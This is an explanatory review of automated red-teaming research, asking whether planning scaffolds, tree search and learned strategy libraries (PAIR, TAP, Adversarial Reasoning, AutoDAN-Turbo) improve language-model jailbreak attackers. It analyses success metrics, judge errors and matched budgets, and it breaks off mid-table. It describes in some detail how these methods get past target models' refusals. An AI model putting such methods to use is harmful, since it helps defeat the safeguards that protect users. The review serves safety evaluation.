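# Does explicit reasoning scaffolding make language-model attackers better red-teamers?

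## How one language model tests another

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix its failures. Developers of language models first had human testers do this by typing into a chat window. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the messages, and a program can run it thousands of times. Some of these attacking models do little more than reword a request and send it again. Others plan, analyze the replies they get and choose from a catalogue of named strategies, which takes more computing and engineering. Researchers disagree about how much these additions help.

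### One round of an automated test

The attacker is the model that writes the attacks, the target is the model under test, and the judge is the model or classifier that decides whether an attack worked. A round begins with a test case, usually a sentence describing something the developer does not want the target to do. The attacker reads the test case and writes a prompt, and the target answers it. The judge then reads the answer, in most set-ups alongside the test case, and returns a verdict or a score.

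Methods differ in what happens after a failed attempt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, an algorithm that gave the attacker its failed prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score to use in writing the next prompt. Each prompt started a new conversation with the target, so the target never saw earlier attempts. PAIR stopped at the first success or when it ran out of attempts. An attacker's query budget is the number of times it may call the target for each test case, and PAIR's was 90.

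*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment in which one language model red-teamed another. The team prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write half a million opening questions, and put them to a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier flagged offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. The team then used these failures to improve the attacker. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for replies that the classifier rated offensive, pushed the share of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of that attacker's questions contained the same word. This drift towards a narrow style of attack is called mode collapse. The percentages are out of date because they describe a chatbot from 2022, but the loop of attacker, target and judge is still the standard method.

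Developers automate the work mainly because people are slow and expensive. Perez and colleagues argued that paying annotators to write test cases limits the number and variety of failures they find. In the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 human-written attacks from a large effort at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*; Gopher had written about thirteen times as many questions, though much simpler ones. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) add in *HarmBench* that testing by hand cannot cover the rare situations a widely used model will meet. Another reason is the effect on testers, who have to read a great deal of toxic text.

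A newer reason to attack one model with another is to train the target to resist. Developers reward it for resisting attacks, which requires many attacks, and a fixed collection of human-written ones runs out quickly. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its own automated attacker, a model trained on such a collection can overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

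Human testers are still useful alongside model attackers. When Perez and colleagues compared their attackers with paid human adversaries, the people and models tested for different weaknesses. The humans' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers look for two main kinds of failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer's policy forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should ignore. People confuse the two often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to explain the difference.

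A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim of someone who has planted instructions in a web page or email that the user asks an AI agent to read. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on what attackers might attempt, from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to making it leak private data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which lets text that should count only as data act as an instruction. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades.

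Prompt injection can also be direct, with the user's own message overriding higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company that built the application. The categories overlap here because a user may override those instructions to get forbidden help.

To score a jailbreak, a judge has to decide whether a passage of text amounts to harmful help, and reasonable judges differ. An injection often aims at an action, such as deleting a directory or sending data to an outside address, and a program can often check whether the action happened. An attacker's record on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about its record on injections.

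### Three things called reasoning

The simplest attacker is the prompt-rewriting attacker, which rewords a request and resubmits it, without a plan or a store of strategies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one that made five separate starts on each request, with up to five rephrasings per start, and used the target model itself to do the rewriting. More complex attackers tend to be described as "reasoning", a word that covers three quite different mechanisms.

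A reasoning scaffold is a set of instructions or code, written by people, that makes the attacker plan, assess its attempts or choose a strategy. PAIR has a small scaffold that requires the attacker to write, alongside each new prompt, an assessment of how it improves on earlier ones. Larger scaffolds add a planning stage before the first prompt, or a strategy library, which is a stored set of strategy descriptions that the attacker retrieves from. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides an attacker that works over several turns of conversation into a strategy, a generator that writes prompts, a refiner that repairs failed prompts, a controller that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop, and an evaluator. A prompt-rewriting attacker has little more than the generator. A scaffold may add any of the other parts, so two attackers described as "scaffolded" can share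 little beyond a generator.

Reasoning can also mean the chain of thought of a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long working before it answers. Such a model learns to deliberate in training, so nobody needs to prescribe the steps. OpenAI built GPT-Red from a reasoning model. It has a terminal, where it drafts attacks as files, and a tool that submits a draft to the target and returns the target's full run with feedback from judges. The attacker can work out what to change between drafts, and it submits a final version when it is satisfied or out of time. The model does the planning itself and uses the surrounding code to access the target.

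The remaining mechanism is external search. A program prompts a language model for many candidate attacks, scores them with a judge, keeps the promising ones and has the model modify those, round after round. Willison describes the search-based attacks in an October 2025 test of twelve published defences this way. Some programs arrange the candidates as a branching tree. Search code is part of a scaffold in the broad sense, but it deserves separate treatment because the program does the selecting, so it can work with an attacker that never plans. The simplest related method is best-of-N sampling, which makes N independent attempts and keeps the most successful.

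Real systems combine these techniques. PAIR asks the attacker for a written assessment, gives it the target's earlier replies and their scores (called reflection), and runs 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds each. If PAIR beats a prompt-rewriting attacker, readers cannot tell from the headline number whether the improvement came from the assessment, the reflection or the parallel searches.

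### Success rates, and what repetition does to them

That headline number is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the judge counts at least one attack as successful. ASR@N allows N attempts per case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name can mislead, because it suggests a share of attacks rather than a share of test cases. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 cases and succeeds exactly once in 40 of them, only 40 of its 1,000 attempts (4%) worked, but the ASR@10 is 40%.

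The effect of repetition is easy to calculate when attempts are independent. Let p_i be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on case i. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p_i, and N attempts in a row all fail with chance (1 − p_i)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left over, and averaging over the n cases gives the expected rate:

ASR@N = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

If every case has the same p, the formula yields these values:

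| Chance per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@25 | ASR@90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 22% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.30 | 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The columns use realistic attempt budgets. The rewriting attacker of Nguyen and colleagues could draw at most 25 replies from the target per case, and PAIR's ceiling is 90. An attacker that succeeds once in twenty attempts looks mediocre at one attempt, respectable at 25 and nearly perfect at 90, even though it doesn't improve between attempts. Repetition alone can look like skill, since this attacker needs only seven attempts to match the single-attempt score of one six times as effective. Large budgets also hide differences in skill. At 90 attempts, attackers with per-attempt success rates of 0.05 and 0.30 get almost the same score.

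The result also depends on how the p_i are distributed across cases, not just on their average. With 100 cases and an ASR@1 of 5%, 25 attempts raise the rate to 72% if each case has a 5% chance of success. If five cases always succeed and the other 95 never do, the rate stays at 5%. Repeated attempts raise the rate most when every case has a small chance of success, so a single-attempt score is a poor guide to the rate after many attempts.

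Repeating a harmful request can work even without an attacker to reword it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. With one try each, none of their three judges counted a success. With 100 tries each, the judge they built on the language model Qwen3 counted 25 of the 50 requests (50%) as successes, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

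Reflection deliberately breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. If the attacker learns from the target's replies, its chance of success should rise with each attempt, and its ASR should climb above the curve for independent attempts. This can be tested by giving the same attacker model the same number of target calls, once in sequence with feedback and once as separate tries. If the two curves match, the scaffolding takes more computation without improving on repeated independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues plotted both curves, and the sequential one was higher.

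### HarmBench and the judges

To compare attackers, researchers need a shared list of test cases, and HarmBench has been one of the most common since 2024. Mazeika and colleagues wrote its 510 harmful behaviours, which cover seven areas: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Two hundred are plain one-line requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material, and 110 come with an image. They tried to remove requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, and to include some harms that a search engine could not supply just as well. In a small check, one of them took 20 requests from each of three lists and spent ten minutes searching Google for each request. The searches succeeded for at least half of the requests from two older lists, and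 for none of the HarmBench requests with background material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) considers these contextual cases particularly important because a realistic setting makes jailbreaks substantially more likely to succeed. Later studies often use only part of the list. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 159 behaviours.

The attack method writes test prompts for each behaviour, the target answers them, and a classifier labels the answers. HarmBench fixes answer length at 512 tokens (short pieces of text) because Mazeika and colleagues had found that length alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under the older keyword-based scoring.

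Judges disagree partly because they use different criteria. The crudest ones search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count a success when they find none. To measure the target's safety separately from its competence, HarmBench's classifier checks whether the target clearly tried to do what the behaviour describes. Faulty code therefore still counts as a success, but mere discussion of the topic does not. The Qwen3 judge of Nguyen and colleagues follows StrongREJECT, a scheme that gives a refusal zero and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is. A clear but useless attempt can thus be correctly judged a success on HarmBench and a failure under StrongREJECT.

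Automated judges also make many mistakes. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompt and reply, then compared six judges with the majority vote. The keyword judge wrongly labeled 23% of the harmless pairs as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, made that mistake on only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time on its own validation set, compared with 88% for a judge built on GPT-4 and 70% for keywords. That was good agreement for 2024, but agreement on a sample of replies does not guarantee a sound attack success rate. In the worst case that Nguyen and colleagues report, one family of attacks scored 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT rules. The attacks translated requests into languages with few speakers, and on one target most of the final replies only translated the request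 back into English.

A judge's errors do not cancel out when attack success rates (ASRs) are compared. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example, two targets both have an α of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One target still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge mostly misses successes on the first and mostly passes failures on the second. The same can happen with two attackers if one of them tends to draw the kind of reply that the judge wrongly passes.

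Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. Even if a judge wrongly passes only 2% of worthless replies, an attacker that makes 90 attempts per case and never succeeds will show an ASR of about 84%, assuming the errors are independent. A search that uses the same judge to choose its candidates may inflate the ASR further, because it selects for replies that the judge passes. HarmBench therefore supplies one classifier for use during an attack and a separate one for the final score.

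### Better than what, at what budget, at finding what?

One attacker may outscore another because its scaffold helped, because it is a reasoning model that plans well without a scaffold, because it is a more capable model overall, or because its developers trained it to attack. Comparisons between complete systems usually vary several of these factors at once.

Testing whether scaffolding makes better red-teamers requires a suitable baseline and a matched budget. The natural baseline is an attacker that rewrites prompts without a scaffold and runs on the same underlying model. Comparing a scaffold on a strong model with plain rewriting by a weak one tests the models rather than the scaffolding. The test should also include resending the request unchanged, as a minimum baseline. The budgets must match in total compute as well as in calls to the target. A planning attacker writes far more text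 per attempt and may call a judge at every step, so two attackers with 25 target calls each can differ several times over in the compute they use.

A failure mode is a kind of weakness, and an instance is one input that exposes it. Developers can patch an instance quickly, but they learn more from a failure mode they did not know about. Attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed list of behaviours measures how many of them an attacker elicited, but not whether the attacks succeeded for the same reason. An attacker could therefore raise its ASR from 60% to 90% while exposing only weaknesses that plain rewriting had already exposed.

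## Self-assessment and tree search

Two attackers from 2023, PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), provided early evidence that scaffolding improves automated red-teaming. PAIR makes the attacker model assess its failures in writing, and TAP adds a tree search. Researchers still use both as baselines. Both papers also report ablations, which remove one component and leave the rest unchanged. These are more useful than the headline scores for judging scaffolds because the attacker model stays the same.

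### PAIR: assess, rewrite, try again

PAIR first gives the attacker instructions containing the test case, a required output format and several worked examples, with explanations of why they might succeed. After each failed attempt, the attacker reads the target's reply and the judge's score, writes a few sentences on what to improve, and then writes the next prompt. Chao and colleagues included this written assessment as a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which had already improved language models' performance on other tasks.

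Each such sequence is called a stream, and PAIR runs N streams in parallel for up to K steps each. The default of 30 streams and 3 steps allows at most 90 target queries. No information passes between streams, which differ only in their random sampling and starting instructions. These instructions come in three versions, built around role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority.

In PAIR's ablations, Mixtral attacked Vicuna, both open models from 2023. The attack success rate (ASR) was 93% with the full scaffold, 87% without the written assessment and 76% without the worked examples. The six-point drop is too small to rely on. If the ablations used 100 test cases, as the main experiment did, the standard error of such a difference is about four points, and Chao and colleagues report 88% elsewhere for the full scaffold with the same two models. The 17-point drop is much harder to attribute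 to chance. Most of the measurable benefit therefore came from the human-written examples, and little from the attacker's written assessment of its own failures.

The team also varied the shape of the search. In streams of up to 12 steps, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and further steps had diminishing returns. Performance fell beyond 50 steps because the attacker got stuck in a loop. The default search is therefore wide and shallow.

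Early successes alone don't show that reflection does nothing. Suppose an attacker that learns nothing faces 100 test cases, with a 50% chance per attempt on half of them and a 1% chance on the other half. It will succeed on about 26 cases at the first attempt, 13 at the second and 7 at the third, because the easy cases run out. Testing whether reflection helps would require comparing 30 streams of three steps with 90 streams of one, the kind of matched comparison that favoured sequential attempts for GPT-Red. PAIR's ablations don't settle whether a second or third step helps, but they give clearer evidence that a growing history of failures didn't help a 2023 attacker in very long runs.

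### TAP: branch, filter, keep the best

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in PAIR. PAIR's streams start with much the same history, so many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies. Worse, most of the prompts drifted off topic and no longer asked for what the test case described. An off-topic prompt in the history also made the next one more likely to be off topic, so showing the attacker bad past attempts can evidently make its later prompts worse.

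TAP deals with both problems by growing a tree of prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt, each with a written assessment as in PAIR.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted off topic.
3. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the run.
4. If no reply earns a 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, each with its own history, for the next round.

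With a limit of ten rounds, TAP can query the target at most 400 times, though most runs ended far sooner. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no pruning in step 2 or step 4.

The original experiments used Vicuna as the attacker, GPT-4 as the evaluator and 50 harmful requests. Against GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest commercial model when the work began, TAP had a success rate of 84% and PAIR 44%. When the team labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, the rates were 76% and 58%, which reduced TAP's lead from 40 points to 18. TAP usually needed fewer queries than PAIR. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, where TAP succeeded more often (60% against 24%) but needed about twice as many queries.

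Mehrotra and colleagues then changed TAP one part at a time. In all the figures below, GPT-4 Turbo is the target and GPT-4 is the final judge.

| Version | ASR | Mean target queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| Success-or-failure scores instead of 1 to 10 | 86% | 23.4 |
| No worked examples or written assessment | 82% | 35.0 |
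| GPT-3.5 Turbo as evaluator | 4% | 4.4 |
| PAIR, for comparison | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching made the largest difference of any change to the search itself. A single chain of prompts sends far fewer queries than a tree, so the team ran the unbranched version 40 times on each request and counted any success. The unbranched version used more queries than full TAP but succeeded on only 24 of 50 requests, compared with 42 for full TAP. Both versions used the same attacker model and instructions, including the written assessment. Any benefit from written reasoning was therefore present in both, so the 36-point difference must come from how the program organised the attempts.

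That is evidence for search, but the unbranched version was a weaker baseline than it looked, because removing the branches also removed most of the refinement. It failed on 26 requests, and each failed request went through all 40 repetitions. Even if the successful requests had used no queries, a mean of 33.1 queries per request leaves at most 64 for each failed request, or fewer than two per repetition. Chains that could have run for ten steps were ending after one or two, probably because the filter had deleted their only candidate.

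The repetitions may also have resembled one another. Mehrotra and colleagues list a setting that restricts the attacker, at each word, to the most likely options making up 10% of the probability, compared with 90% in PAIR's own experiments. Restarting from the same history under the narrower setting would tend to produce near-copies, so many of the 40 attempts might add little. The ablation shows that a tree beats many short, similar chains, but it gives less evidence about how a tree would compare with longer or more varied ones.

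The other rows help to separate the effects of reasoning and search. Together, the worked examples and written assessment mainly made the attacker more efficient. Without them, TAP succeeded on only one fewer of the 50 requests but needed about 50% more queries. Finer scoring made no measurable difference. TAP did just as well when the evaluator returned only "success" or "failure", which gave every surviving prompt the same score, so the program had to choose its ten arbitrarily. Keeping the best candidates therefore seems to have mattered less than producing several and discarding those that had gone off topic.

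The evaluator did need to be a capable model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo filled that role, it scored failed attacks as successes, which ended runs early and cut the ASR to 4%. The original TAP thus paired a fairly weak attacker with a much stronger evaluator. Its results support the view that scaffolding helps, since assessment is part of a scaffold, but they give little support to the narrower idea that an attacker improves by deliberating.

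### The same attackers on newer models

Those results describe targets from 2023 and 2024, and few testers now run PAIR as its designers recommended. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a study of jailbreaks framed as research, calls the default of 30 streams by 3 steps prohibitively expensive for large-scale tests on frontier commercial models, and uses 3 streams by 5 steps for its low-budget runs. This lowers the maximum from 90 queries to 15 and makes the search narrow and deep, which goes against PAIR's own ablations. PAIR also originally cut off every reply at 150 tokens. A reasoning model can spend much of that on its chain of thought, leaving the attacker only a fragment to reflect on. The study raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. Settings like these may partly explain a low score for PAIR in a recent paper.

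Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, giving PAIR and TAP the same Mixtral attacker and counting only the first ten target queries. Across five small open models, TAP averaged 72.6% and PAIR 58.8% on 100 requests. The gap was wider on two of the three commercial models, at 62% against 22% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 67% against 39% on GPT-4.1 mini. Both methods did far worse on Claude Haiku 5.5, at 15% against 2%. Tree search therefore keeps its advantage when target calls are equal, although TAP still spends extra computation on candidates that it filters out.

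Two details in the same experiments qualify this result. The percentages come from HarmBench's classifier. On StrongREJECT, which also grades the quality of an answer, TAP and PAIR were almost level on the open models, at 0.725 and 0.716 out of 1, and PAIR was slightly ahead on Claude Haiku 5.5. TAP may be getting more replies that comply without getting much more useful content. Its advantage also depended on the attacker. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna and attacked a small Qwen model, TAP fell from 76% to 32%, below PAIR, which fell from 57% to 37%. (In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) similarly found that TAP's results ranged from 41% to 94% depending on the attacker.) TAP won easily in its original experiments, which also used Vicuna as the attacker, but there TAP had GPT-4 as its evaluator and up to 400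 queries.

TAP and PAIR now mostly fail against stronger targets. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP's success rate was 8.5% on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. PAIR's was 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, but those runs covered only part of the test set. Franco abandoned the PAIR run on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

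The small gap between TAP and PAIR is hard to interpret. PAIR could query the target up to 96 times, compared with at most 36 for TAP. But on Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes flagged by PAIR's judge, compared with 54.4% for TAP. PAIR stops when its judge reports a success, so false positives must have ended many searches early.

Franco also tried a one-shot persuasion attack, which rewords a request once and gets no feedback. It succeeded 0.4% of the time on Fable 5, so TAP's search raised the success rate about twelvefold. On Fable 5.1 it succeeded 7.6% of the time, within about one percentage point of TAP, so search made little difference. The attacker model changed between the two sets of tests, which may account for some of the one-shot attack's improvement, but the comparison between the two attacks within each set still holds. Roughly half of TAP's successes against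 both Fable models came in the first of its three rounds, before the attacker had seen any reply.

### Adversarial Reasoning: a signal from inside the target

Later steps may achieve so little partly because refusals are uninformative. If a target refuses ten prompts in similar words, neither the attacker nor the judge can tell which came closest to succeeding. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) obtained a finer signal from the probabilities the target assigned to possible next tokens.

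For each test case they fixed a short opening sentence in which the target would agree to the request. Let its tokens be y₁, …, y_l. For an attack prompt P, the loss is

L(P) = −Σ log Pr(y_i | P, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

The loss is low when the target is likely to begin its answer with that sentence. It can be computed without a full answer, and it differs between prompts even when the target refuses them all.

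The search works on a set of written instructions to the attacker rather than on the attack prompts. In each round, the attacker follows the current instructions to write 16 prompts, and the program sorts them by loss. The program does the sorting because, in early trials, small models had trouble ordering long prompts by the numbers attached to them. A feedback model reads prompts from the sorted list, without their losses, and explains why the better ones might be better. A refiner model then uses the explanation to revise the instructions. The program repeats the feedback and revision steps eight times to get eight new versions, scores each version by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces, and expands the best one next. It keeps up to 32 versions so it can go back to an older one if the new ones are worse.

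Sabbaghi and colleagues compared the method with PAIR and a version of TAP on 50 HarmBench behaviours, and checked the successes by hand. Mixtral served as attacker, feedback model and refiner in every row except the last, where Vicuna filled all three roles. The "hardened" targets had extra training against jailbreaks.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
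| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, Vicuna as attacker | 20% | 18% | 64% |

A 12-point lead over TAP is six behaviours out of 50, which is weak evidence on any single target, but Adversarial Reasoning leads in every row. In the last row, which uses the weak attacker, TAP again failed to beat PAIR, while Adversarial Reasoning came close to the score PAIR reached with the much stronger Mixtral. Scaffolding does seem to compensate for a weak model here.

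Adversarial Reasoning also found a larger share of its jailbreaks in later steps than PAIR did. On Llama 2, the team extended PAIR to 15 steps to match Adversarial Reasoning. Only two of PAIR's jailbreaks, 11% of its total, came after the third step, compared with 37% for Adversarial Reasoning. On the hardened Llama 3, 57% of Adversarial Reasoning's successes came after the third step. Reflection apparently keeps helping for more steps when the feedback distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

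To check that the feedback model was using the ranking, the team reran the attack on ten behaviours where it had succeeded, this time changing the order of the prompts. It succeeded on four with a random order and on five with the order reversed. Because the prompts were the same kind of material either way, this suggests that the verbal analysis helps the attack. However, the team chose those ten behaviours because the attack had succeeded on them once, and an unchanged rerun might also have failed on some. A reversed ranking should also have done worse than a random one if the attacker were faithfully following the advice.

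The budgets were far from equal. A full run makes 240 target queries and, by Sabbaghi and colleagues' count, another 1,920 evaluations of the loss. PAIR's default allows 90 queries and no loss evaluations. The comparison therefore changes the scaffold, the compute and the available information at once. Running TAP with the loss in place of the evaluator's score would show how much the feedback model and refiner add beyond the better signal.

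The extra access also limits who can use the method. Developers can read their own models' output probabilities, and anyone can read an open model's, but outside testers of a commercial model usually see only text. To attack closed models, the team ran the search on open ones and sent the resulting prompts to the closed ones. Sending only the best prompt worked poorly. On o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, it succeeded at most 14% of the time, below PAIR's 16% and TAP's 20%. Sending every prompt the search had produced, up to 240 per behaviour, raised the rate to 56% when three open models supplied the loss. On GPT-4o the same procedure reached 86%, about level with TAP's 88%. The closed target's replies never influence the next prompt in these transfer attacks, so the gain from sending up to 240 prompts comes from their number and variety, not from reflection on the target.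 The closed targets all date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how the method would do against the models that Franco tested.

Outside testers may have a partial substitute. Tan and colleagues' attacker uses a judge that gives each reply separate ratings for engagement, relevance, specificity and completeness, based only on the text. With ten queries, the attacker averaged 84.4% on the five open models, 11.8 points above TAP. With the weak Vicuna as the attacking model, it still reached 78% on the Qwen model, compared with 32% for TAP. But it also switches between named strategies when it gets stuck, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the richer feedback.

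## Strategy libraries and attack programs

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one test case to the next, so the attacker may rediscover the same approach hundreds of times. A strategy library lets the attacker reuse what worked when a similar obstacle comes up. Some newer systems also let a model rewrite the code that runs the attack. Papers on these systems report some of the largest gains from scaffolding, but often against weak baselines or with many more target calls.

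### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, describe an attacker that compiles its own library. They define a strategy by its effect, as any text that raises the score when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The system uses four models: an attacker, a target, a scorer that rates each reply during the attack, and a summariser that puts strategies into words. It works like this:

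1. The attacker makes repeated attempts at a request with no strategy to guide it. The program logs each prompt, reply and score.
2. The program draws two attempts from the log at random. If the second scored higher, the summariser compares the two prompts and writes a name and a short definition for whatever the better one did differently. It sees the names and definitions already in the library, so that it can avoid duplicates.
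3. The program stores the strategy, with the better prompt as an example, under an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings.
4. On a later request, the program embeds the target's latest reply and finds the stored replies closest to it. Of the strategies filed under those replies, it gives the attacker the ones that had raised the score most.

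The program therefore chooses a strategy by the type of refusal rather than the topic of the request. A strategy that got past one refusal may get past a similar one, even when the request is about something else. The first attempt at each request uses no strategy because there is no reply to match yet.

The attacker's instructions depend on the largest score gain among the retrieved strategies, on a scale where a score of 8.5 counts as success. If a strategy had raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker must use only that one. If the best gain was between 2 and 5, the attacker gets several strategies and may combine them. If it was below 2, the program tells the attacker to avoid the retrieved strategies and find another.

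Liu and colleagues started the library with 50 requests, then made five passes through the 400 text requests in HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. The program added a strategy whenever an attempt outscored the previous one. The team then froze the library and ran the final test on the same 400 requests they had used to build it. This overlap explains little of the result, though, because the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

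### What the library adds

With Gemma 7B, a small open model, as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged 56.4% across eight targets, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. Replacing Gemma with Llama 3 70B, which is ten times larger, raised AutoDAN-Turbo's average only to 57.7%. The targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute rates are out of date.

A list of strategies was not enough by itself. PAP, which draws on 40 persuasion techniques catalogued by people, averaged 11.1%, well below PAIR. Rainbow Teaming, which refines prompts built on eight human-written strategies, averaged 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead also looks less impressive on StrongREJECT, which takes the quality of the answers into account. It averaged 0.24 out of 1, against 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming.

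Liu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of target calls while the library was still growing. With Llama 3 8B as the target, the attack success rates were:

| Target calls per request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| 15 | 13.1% | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| 25 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 37.8% |
| 75 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
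| 125 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 60.5% |

AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rises faster than repeated attempts alone would explain. The rate was 12.7% at ten calls. If its attempts were independent and never improved, the rate at 25 calls would be at most 1 − (1 − 0.127)^2.5, or about 29%, because the requests that survive ten attempts are on average harder. The actual rate was 37.8%, and AutoDAN-Turbo exceeds the limit calculated this way on all seven targets in the comparison. Its later attempts were therefore better, though not necessarily because of the library. PAIR also exceeds its limit on some targets between 10 and 15 calls, so any kind of feedback may improve attempts at first.

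The flat columns for PAIR and TAP are harder to believe. Both methods rely on random variation, so five times as many attempts should produce at least a few more successes. On the three Llama 2 targets and Gemini Pro, their plateaus match their scores in the paper's separate HarmBench comparison to the decimal, so some of the flat stretches may be a fixed benchmark score carried forward. Liu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's writing is, to zero throughout their experiments. If that included the baselines, most of PAIR's parallel streams would have repeated one another. AutoDAN-Turbo clearly makes better use of a large budget than these versions of PAIR and TAP, but PAIR with properly random sampling might not have stopped at 16.6%.

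Once its strategy library was built, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 target calls per successful attempt, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. These averages exclude failed attempts, which use the most calls. If every failed request used the full limit of 150 calls, AutoDAN-Turbo would average about 69 calls per request and PAIR about 126. PAIR would then use less than twice as many calls as AutoDAN-Turbo, rather than about eight times as many, and this doesn't count the roughly 50,000 calls used to build the library.

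Other experiments varied the library's contents. One library held only 21 strategies, drawn from runs in which Llama 2 7B was both attacker and target. Using a frozen copy of this library, Gemma averaged a 48.9% success rate across seven targets. With its own library of 73 strategies, learned on the test requests themselves, it averaged 52.5%. Changing the attacker model made a larger difference than changing the library. Using the same 21 strategies against Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 39.2% of requests and Llama 3 70B on 57.0%.

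The team also added seven strategies from academic papers. Adding them at the start, to an empty library, raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B from 36.6% to 38.4%. Adding them after the system had gone 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy raised it to 40.8%, possibly because the attacker then had more strategies to combine them with. On GPT-4 Turbo, with Llama 3 70B attacking, late addition raised the rate from 88.5% to 93.4%. With Gemma attacking, the reported gain was from 73.8% to 81.9%, but Gemma's rate on that target without human strategies is 83.8% in the main results, and the additions didn't improve on that figure.

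None of these comparisons removes the library. The cleanest test would switch off retrieval and keep the attacker, scorer and number of attempts the same. Without that test, the evidence supports treating a library of about twenty strategies as a reusable aid that needs few resources, but doesn't show how much of AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over PAIR and TAP comes from the library.

### Searching over the library

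AutoDAN-Turbo writes only one prompt per round from the strategies it retrieves. Liu and Xiao (2025), in *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, kept its published library and tried two ways of using more computation in each round. Best-of-N sampling writes N prompts from the same retrieved strategies. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It retrieves a pool of K strategies, tries W of them individually (W is the beam width), and then tries adding each unused strategy in the pool to each of those W. It keeps the W best combinations and repeats the process until they reach a maximum size C.

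In both cases the best attempt goes back to the attacker for the next round. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was both attacker and scorer, and HarmBench's classifier judged the final results on 400 requests.

| Search in each round | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
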